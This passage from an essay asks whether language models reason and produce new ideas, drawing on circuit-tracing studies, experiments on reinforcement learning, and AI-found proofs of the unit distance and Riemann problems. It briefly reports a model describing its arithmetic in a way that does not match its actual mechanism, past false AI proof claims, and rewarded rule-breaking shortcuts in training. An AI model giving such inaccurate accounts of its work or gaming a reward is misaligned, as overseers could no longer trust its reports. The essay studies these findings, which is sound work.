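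The written rules may not have produced the moves, either. According to TNW, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. At that setting, it presumably wrote little or no separate reasoning before each move. If so, its procedure must have been mostly in its hidden states, and we can't identify it from a score.

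### Changing a step inside the model

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) studies the hidden states of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It breaks them into features, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. It then traces which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, a method called circuit tracing.

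The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that it reached this answer partly through an intermediate step. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They also found that Dallas had some direct influence on the answer, an association the model could have learned because texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin.

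The researchers tested this by leaving the word "Dallas" in the prompt but replacing the Texas features with those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". The answer changed to the capital of the substituted state, so it depended on the middle step.

A test score would have counted "Austin" as correct however the model had reached it. Changing the question wouldn't have helped much, because a model that answers "Sacramento" when Dallas is replaced with Oakland may have associated Oakland with Sacramento too. The swap changes the state but leaves Dallas in the prompt, so any association with Dallas still favours Austin. The model nevertheless gives the capital of the substituted state.

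Each step could still be a lookup, since going from Dallas to Texas or from Texas to Austin takes only a memorised fact. The steps look like reasoning only in combination, when the result of one lookup becomes the input to the next. The researchers also say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't assume the model works this way in general.

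The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the sum, while another calculated its last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the mechanism the researchers found.

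The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that contained no sum, such as when the model was predicting the publication year of a journal volume, apparently by adding the volume number to a starting year. This is the generality that Shea's distinction requires. Millière and Buckner describe a clearer case in a small transformer that learned to follow chains of variables, such as finding that *c* is 7 given *a* = 7, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*. It relied on shallow shortcuts early in training but later learned a mechanism that passed the value along the chain regardless of the specific variables and values. Interventions on its hidden states confirmed that it used this mechanism.

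That counts as reasoning by Buckner's standard. It may also count by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, although Millière and Buckner leave open whether the network's states are sentence-like enough. It doesn't meet the taking condition, because these experiments don't show that a network takes one thing to support another.

Large language models may have general reasoning procedures and not always use them. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that some models have a general circuit for syllogisms, but that what the models have learned about the world can override it. For example, the argument that all birds can fly, penguins are birds, and so penguins can fly is valid, but its conclusion is false, so a model with the circuit may still call it invalid. Someone who saw only the model's answer might wrongly conclude that it had never learned the rule.

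## Whether trial-and-error training gives language models new ways of reasoning

A language model can contain a general rule and still give answers that do not follow it, as some models seem to do with syllogisms. So if, after reinforcement learning, a model solves a problem it failed before, it may have acquired a new procedure or started to use one it already had, and it is hard to tell which.

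### Training on answers a program can check

To improve reasoning, developers use problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, competition problems with numerical answers, and programming tasks with tests. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
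2. A checking program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the chain of thought.
3. The training routine subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. It then adjusts the model's numbers so that text from attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and text from the others less probable.

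In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at 47 × 23 are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore make success more common only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

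### Many attempts at the same problem

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish a new ability from a rare one that training has made common. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts is

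1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 50%. Someone who gave each model one attempt would probably see the base model fail, and might credit the trained model with a new ability. Giving the base model 1,000 attempts would probably reveal that it could already solve the problem.

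The measure needs a limit on *k*. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write nearly any proof that fits in its output. Whether a solution was "already in" the base model is therefore a matter of degree. It was there in a useful sense if the model produces it once in a hundred attempts, but not if producing it would take longer than the age of the universe.

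### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

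Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems on 1% of attempts. If training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers its rate on the second to zero, its average score on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%. Given 1,000 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

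In one training run, Yue and colleagues saw accuracy on the training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that training makes the base model's successful ways of reasoning more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones.

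They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is calculated from the average probability that a model gives to each token of a text, and it is lower when those probabilities are higher. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, much like the solutions the base model was most likely to write itself. But this test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a rare step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of near certainty, the perplexity rises by less than 1%, even though that token might begin the idea on which the solution depends.

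The pass@*k* results are stronger evidence, partly because the same test did detect new abilities in a small model trained by distillation, which means training it to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought. The distilled model beat its base model at every *k* tested. So small models can gain abilities that show up at large *k*, but they didn't gain them from reinforcement learning in these experiments.

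### Whether the base models were guessing

More attempts also mean more chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its chain of thought was also sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after the base model's training data was collected. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

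There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning several times and checked some of its judgments themselves. That model had only 8 billion parameters. Base models also tend to write untidily, which might lead such a model to mark sound reasoning as bad.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read some of the solutions. They took school arithmetic problems that the base model got right at least once, but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these 25 problems, it had produced at least one sound chain of thought. It had also done so for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems it solved, leaving aside one unclear case. The base models overtook the trained ones in programming too, where a lucky guess is nearly impossible because a program has to pass every test. Guessing probably inflates the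 base models' scores on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically why checking only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. Overall, 27% of attempts are right. Sound attempts do better than this on average and flawed ones do worse, so training favours sound reasoning even though only the answers are checked. This is compatible with reweighting, because it explains how sound reasoning becomes more common once the model sometimes produces it, but not how a model could start to reason in a way that it never had.

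### A language with known rules

Neither side could say exactly what the base models had already learned, because the pretraining data weren't available. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a model only on a small artificial language they had invented.

The language has 20 letters. Its rules allow each letter to expand into certain longer strings, and each of those strings to contract back into its letter. For example, *b* might expand into *dff* and *c* into *ae*. The pretraining data contained long chains of steps, with each step applying one rule once. During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long word to a particular letter. It earned a reward if it reached that letter and wrote its steps in the right format, even if some steps broke the rules.

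The model could write only 256 tokens per attempt. At the easiest of five levels, a solution that applied one rule at a time would fit within this limit. At the second level, the shortest such solution was one step too long, and each later level added another step. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the last two. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

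It did this by compressing several steps into one. If *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, the model could go straight from *bae* to *a*. It also learned to do separate contractions at once, such as turning *dffae* into *bc*. Neither kind of step occurred in the pretraining data. Early in reinforcement learning, the model mostly got better at applying single rules. Compressed sequences became common only after about 5,000 rounds and overtook single steps at around 12,500. By the end, most of them repeated compressions the model had found earlier, so it was drawing on methods it had built up rather than finding a new one by luck each time.

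Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. The simpler method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more shortcuts that broke the rules. This is probably because it never learns from failures. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both of the failures. Imitation copies the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it appears in 100% of the failures but only 50% of the successes.

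The compressed steps also depended on pretraining. They didn't reliably appear in models whose pretraining had contained few contractions in a row, and adding more contractions didn't help if they remained scattered. The model needed pretraining examples that reduced a word step after step, so that reinforcement learning could then shorten those sequences.

The compressed steps do fairly well on the working test for a new procedure. They are known to be absent from the data, and they solve problems that the old procedure can't solve within the limit. But the limit is artificial, and the old procedure would also have worked with a higher one. Merging two known steps is also arguably a small edit, like skipping a line of algebra. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build modest procedures that the base model practically never uses.

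The researchers repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion adjustable numbers, simplify logical circuits. They gave the circuits' components meaningless names so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about logic, and taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits when this method took few enough steps, but rarely solved those that needed more, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each.

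The trained model applied some of what it had learned to new cases. Because "*Y* or *Y*, but not both" is always false, "*X*, or (*Y* or *Y*, but not both)" simplifies to *X*. Neither stage of training had required this simplification, but the model used it correctly in seven of the nine circuits where it applied. The model also had 11 opportunities to simplify "*X* and *Y*, or *X*" to *X*, which relies on a different principle, but never did so. It had therefore generalised a method but had not learned to simplify circuits in general.

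### What the model must already know

Two studies from December 2025 tested when reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million adjustable numbers on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not count. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in one attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). On longer problems, it also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, when the models practiced on problems that took 11 to 14 operations, a few of which the base model could already solve. Practice on much easier or much harder problems helped less.

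This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming material that is common in pretraining data, so the base models had little left to gain at large *k*. Models have more to gain on tasks that are rare in that data.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, in which the same kind of arithmetic appeared in a different story. The pretraining examples from this setting were all of the simplest kind, with two operations, whereas reinforcement learning used both settings equally and included problems with up to 20. Reinforcement learning didn't carry the skill over to the second setting when none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data came from it, but at 1% the skill carried over well, even to problems with 20 operations.

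Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied two skills, recalling a fact learned in training and finding a fact in a supplied text. They invented thousands of biographies so that the model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, couldn't have read about the people before. A question that needs both skills might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The text names the editor, but the model has to recall who her partner is.

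They taught one copy of the model the two skills separately and trained another copy directly on combined questions. The second copy answered 90% of combined questions correctly when they followed familiar patterns, but only 18% when they involved a relation, such as "adviser", that no training question had used. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then helped the first copy much more than the second. The first copy still did better than it had before this training when allowed 512 attempts, while the second copy's improvement disappeared by about 32 attempts. Copies that had learned only one of the two skills didn't generalise well.

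Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates a new skill if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones. The claim that it creates a new skill is slightly too strong. Before reinforcement learning, the copy with separate skills already answered between 24% and 35% of combined questions correctly, so it must have been combining the skills some of the time. Reinforcement learning made it combine them much more reliably, and on questions it had almost never answered correctly.

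### Choosing between two supplied methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found less novelty. They used a model of the same size and gave it arithmetic problems modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards through the operations suits the first kind of problem, and working backwards from the end suits the second.

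The researchers taught one group of models only the forward method, a second only the backward method, and a third both, with the method chosen at random for each example. These examples had two to five operations. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives the percentage of these longer problems that the models solved on one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

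| Methods taught | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

Models that could already use both methods quickly learned which to use for which problem. Those that could use only one improved at using it on problems it suited, but none learned the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no new reasoning patterns, though they leave open whether much longer training might produce some.

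The researchers also tested whether models could learn to chain several problems together, feeding each answer into the next. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five problems if the models had already seen chains of two. Models that had seen only single problems did not improve with training, even though they could solve each part.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose model learned to combine two skills without seeing an example of the combination. The results may differ because the models succeeded by chance at different rates. Cheng's model already answered at least about a quarter of the combined questions correctly, so training had correct answers to reinforce. A model that has never chained problems may fail every attempt at a chain of three, in which case it learns nothing from GRPO.

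### How far the studies agree

In each of the controlled studies, reinforcement learning used parts that earlier training had supplied. In the artificial language, the parts were single rules and the habit of applying them in sequence. In the biographies, they were recall and reading, and in the disguised arithmetic, they were two complete methods. None of the models invented a procedure whose parts were missing from its earlier training.

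The two experiments differ in how much the training builds new methods out of existing ones. The disguised arithmetic fits the reweighting view well, since each useful method was already complete. The artificial language doesn't fit it, because the compressed steps were absent from the data and solved problems that the base model failed 1,024 times. Reweighting could include this result only in a very broad sense, on the grounds that the base model must have given those steps some tiny probability. The term would then cover both making a common method slightly more common and making a practically unreachable one routine, so it would be of little use for judging novelty.

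A new procedure can be made from old parts, as the pupil who paired 1 with 100 showed, so it is more useful to ask how much the finished procedure differs from its parts. In these studies it differs little. The models merged a few steps or used two skills together, whereas the pupil also had to see the sum in a different way.

### From small models to the largest systems

These results may not hold for the largest systems, and it is hard to predict in which direction those systems would differ. None of the controlled experiments used a model with more than 4 billion adjustable numbers. Wen and colleagues note that even outside controlled experiments, the cost of this training has kept most studies to models with 32 billion or fewer.

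Some evidence suggests that the effect of training depends on the model's size. Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, found that models with half a billion adjustable numbers showed no strategies such as checking their own work, and gained little from reinforcement learning. Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion showed some of these strategies and learned to use them more. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 to 9 billion stayed well ahead of their starting versions as the number of attempts (*k*) grew, while the lead of a 1.5-billion model shrank. But that comparison stopped at 16 attempts, and in Yue's experiments the base models often needed far more to catch up.

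A larger model has more parts to combine and will succeed at more hard problems by chance, so reinforcement learning could build more from it. It was also trained on more text, so a procedure that looks new after reinforcement learning is more likely to have been in its pretraining data. The amount of training matters too. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base version can do, and suggested that practice with many rounds of action and feedback might produce experiences that single answers can't.

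Artificial tasks are also unusually well defined. In the invented language, a program can list every rule and check whether each step is valid. Mathematics has no complete list of the methods a solver might combine, and the useful combinations may be much longer. Training on one narrow task might also encourage shortcuts that training on thousands of different tasks would not.

The main advantage of the small studies is that the researchers knew their models' training data, or at least had disguised the task well enough to limit how much that data could help. Outsiders can't check the training data of the largest systems in the same way, but they can more easily take a finished product, such as a proof, and compare its method with what mathematicians have published.

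## Whether machine-found proofs contain new ideas

Mathematicians had a good opportunity to make that comparison in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and published it with their comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the proof's crucial ideas to earlier number theorists, but one of the nine credits the model with original ideas. Whether both views can be right depends on how the proof works.

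### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using longer steps. In a grid, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. There are 16 such steps, counting every direction. If we shrink a large grid until √65 becomes one unit, most points have 16 partners, which makes about 8*n* pairs.

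The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by 17, the next such prime, doubles the number of steps to 32. But each new prime is larger than the last and makes the steps longer, so the grid has to grow to fit them. The best balance between the number of steps and their length gives *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero very slowly as *n* grows.

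Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts agreed. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed number *δ* above zero, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*.

### How the construction works

The doubling comes from a number system called the Gaussian integers, which treats the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Likewise, 13 equals (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of length √65:

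(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*.

Each prime therefore offers a choice between two factors, and the choices multiply. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, called number fields. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, which uses a single prime, the construction goes roughly like this:

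1. Take a sequence of number fields in which each number has *f* coordinates, with *f* growing along the sequence. Each coordinate is itself a point in a plane. The fields are of a special kind in which a number that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them.
2. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into *f* pairs of factors in every field. Allow *k* + 1 choices for each pair, which makes (*k* + 1)*ᶠ* products.
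3. Sort the products into classes, of which each field has a limited number. Some class must contain at least an average share of the products, and comparing the members of that class yields many numbers of length exactly 1. These are the steps.
4. Take a high-dimensional grid of numbers from the field, keep those whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of the centre, and then discard all but one coordinate. This puts the points on a plane, where any two that differ by one of the steps are one unit apart.

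The numbers of points and steps both grow exponentially with *f*. Suppose there are *Aᶠ* points and each has about *Bᶠ* partners. The number of pairs is then about *n*^(1 + log *B*/log *A*), ignoring a factor of 2. If *A* were a million and *B* were 2, the exponent would be about 1.05 for every *f*.

The number of classes could grow so fast that few steps remain, or the grid could become too sparse. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides infinite "towers" of fields in which both losses are limited, so a large enough *k* outweighs them.

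### How much the model did alone

According to OpenAI, the model is general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no additional software for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics in one go, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to help improve the exposition. People therefore chose the problem and tidied the text, but nobody is reported to have suggested the method.

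The mathematicians could also read the model's chain of thought. One of them, Arul Shankar, reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly, but worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It wrote that the best arrangements might need enormously complicated algebraic numbers and that "number fields deserve a closer look."

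Melanie Matchett Wood warns that the announcement leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures matter for judging how reliable such models are, but they don't affect whether this proof, which is correct, contains anything new.

### Nine verdicts

| Mathematician | Verdict on the proof |
|---|---|
| Noga Alon | An outstanding achievement that uses fairly sophisticated tools in an elegant way |
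| Thomas Bloom | A natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own construction |
| Timothy Gowers | Good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, though a few short hints might have led an expert most of the way |
| Daniel Litt | Clever and natural, and the first autonomous AI result he finds exciting in itself |
| Will Sawin | No overall verdict, but an explanation of why the most natural generalisation fails |
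| Arul Shankar | A very "human" but extremely ingenious proof, from a model capable of original ideas |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Good enough for any journal; unsurprising in hindsight, but intimidating to work out |
| Victor Wang | A reminder of the power of an idea that had already proved decisive elsewhere |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | A beautiful application, which suitable experts would have found if they had looked for a counterexample |

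The proof's ingredients are old. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument, though they needed only one number from it and this proof needs many. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof requires. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres, but those problems are naturally high-dimensional, while Erdős's question is about the plane.

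Alon and colleagues describe letting the size of the field grow without limit as "a novel ingredient". Shankar likewise says the originality lies in fixing the primes while varying the field, and in using a tower of fields to do so. His view is compatible with the joint paper's list of predecessors because the originality he describes is in how the parts are combined.

Sawin explains that this arrangement was hard to find because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more points from it. This gives essentially the same bound for every field, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of fields would help. Tsimerman had tried to construct a counterexample from number fields of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

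### Gowers's hints and Bloom's four conditions

Gowers, a Fields medallist, first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to require a major new idea. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened.

To make the comparison more exact, he proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty is something like 2*ᵏ* + *t*, because experts without the hints could try all 2*ᵏ* possibilities, which is 1,024 for ten bits.

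For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is nominally one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers counts a surprising hint as longer. If experts had thought the conjecture 95% likely to be true, learning that it was false would have given them about 4.3 bits. The second hint would lead them to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try number fields of increasing size with primes of bounded size, though he thought some difficult work would remain.

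Gowers guesses that these hints are fairly short in total. Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a related problem, about the smallest number of different distances *n* points can have, and he thinks their solution would have needed many more hints because it used several surprising ideas. He admits to "speculating wildly". He also expects AI to produce proofs that are harder to explain away.

This is a sensible way to think about difficulty but a poor measure of novelty. A short hint can point to something that nobody has done, as "try a closed chain" would have done for Kekulé. Hints are also much easier to write once you have the proof. Tsimerman similarly says that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

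Bloom, who had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems a month earlier, explains why people had missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to:

- spend significant time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős consistently believed;
- think that it was worth exploring other number fields at length;
- know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory could finish the job.

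The model met all four conditions. Bloom attributes its success to combining great patience with familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Wood similarly believes that the right experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long searching as they spent studying the model's proof. But asking them to look for a counterexample would have given them Gowers's first hint.

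### What people did with the technique

The nine mathematicians who judged the proof also improved it. The model had used many primes with a choice of two factors for each, which required careful control over how they all split. After reading its proof, Sawin saw that one prime with many choices would be enough. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. Their own version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but OpenAI reports that Sawin has since shown *δ* can be 0.014.

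Sawin also tried to extend the technique to two related problems and met serious obstacles in both. In the distinct distances problem studied by Guth and Katz, a prime of size 101 improves the count by a factor of only about 1.01, far too little to outweigh the losses. The obstacles are similar but worse in the three-dimensional unit distance problem.

Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches us anything new about discrete geometry. The proof shows that deep number theory is more useful for such problems than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. A new technique doesn't always lead to many further results, and it is too early to say how many this one will produce.

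### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some "trivial" ones. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, whereas Gauss's method predicts about 78,627 (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026).

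Alpöge did not publish a paper. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day brought the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that people have already formalised in Lean.) The communities had full confidence in the proof because they had confirmed four things:

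1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had carefully vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. The raw proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

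A kernel is a small program that tests each step of a proof against basic logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A proof could also wrongly assume what it is supposed to prove. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a checker named Sutherland found that the Riemann hypothesis proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

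### What Alpöge supplied and what he credits to Claude

Claude had more help with this proof than OpenAI's model had with the unit distance problem. In a note that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas, one of them already new, from a simplified "toy setting". He then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

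The note gives one example of what Claude contributed. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. His argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times over that a function is zero at a point, which can be found by differentiating. For instance, (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at *x* = 2, so its first two derivatives are also zero there. But there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 8.

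Alpöge's substitute is a chain of "theta lifts", which transform one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the effect of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over the primes up to *X* should have √*X* lifts, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says that Claude had tens of such ideas.

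He admits that his evidence on this is limited. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. His description of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the gap in his knowledge is mainly in higher-rank automorphic forms, the area that includes the theta lifts. He also works for the company that makes Claude.

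Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". That seems a reasonable description of the division of labour in the note, but it leaves open whether the machine found a new idea or applied old ones very quickly.

### Tao's remark

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026, before either proof, that he was "pretty sure" proving the hypothesis would require someone to create a new type of mathematics or discover a new connection between unconnected areas. If he was right and the proof is correct, it must contain one or the other.

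This argument depends entirely on Tao's prediction, which he made without a proof to examine. The prediction could be wrong. Gowers says that the unit distance problem had also seemed to need a major new idea, but the solution used existing ideas in an unexpected way. A very long proof might also rely on an enormous amount of routine work where people had expected a shortcut.

Some evidence supports Tao's view. In August 2026, Claude produced a weaker result about the zeros. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, and quotes James Maynard of Oxford as seeing "no pathway" from its approaches to the hypothesis. The November proof presumably needed a different approach, and joining Stepanov's argument to chains of theta lifts sounds like the sort of connection Tao had in mind. But that description of the proof comes from Alpöge's own provisional summary, and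 an approach that was new to Claude may not have been new to mathematics.

### What a proof checker cannot tell us

Suppose one proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 adds them in order, and another pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. Lean would accept both because every step is valid, but its check would not show that the second proof contains an idea the first lacks. To find that, someone would have to read the proofs or use a program designed to compare methods.

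The same is true of Alpöge's 17 million lines. The checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't distinguish an original step from a standard one. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain "the new ideas in this proof", but their four checks didn't test whether the proof contains any.

The length of the code doesn't show whether it contains new ideas either. The code builds only on Mathlib, so it has to prove every other result it uses, however old. Much of it may also be unnecessary. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge says that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that the 250,000 pages he had mentioned for a written version were a joke. Datta reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. If so, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, and any new ideas are in those lines or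 in a still shorter version.

The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Both events were a shock, but Go players could see move 37 as soon as AlphaGo played it, whereas mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have not yet been able to see the equivalent of that move.

### Theorems and understanding

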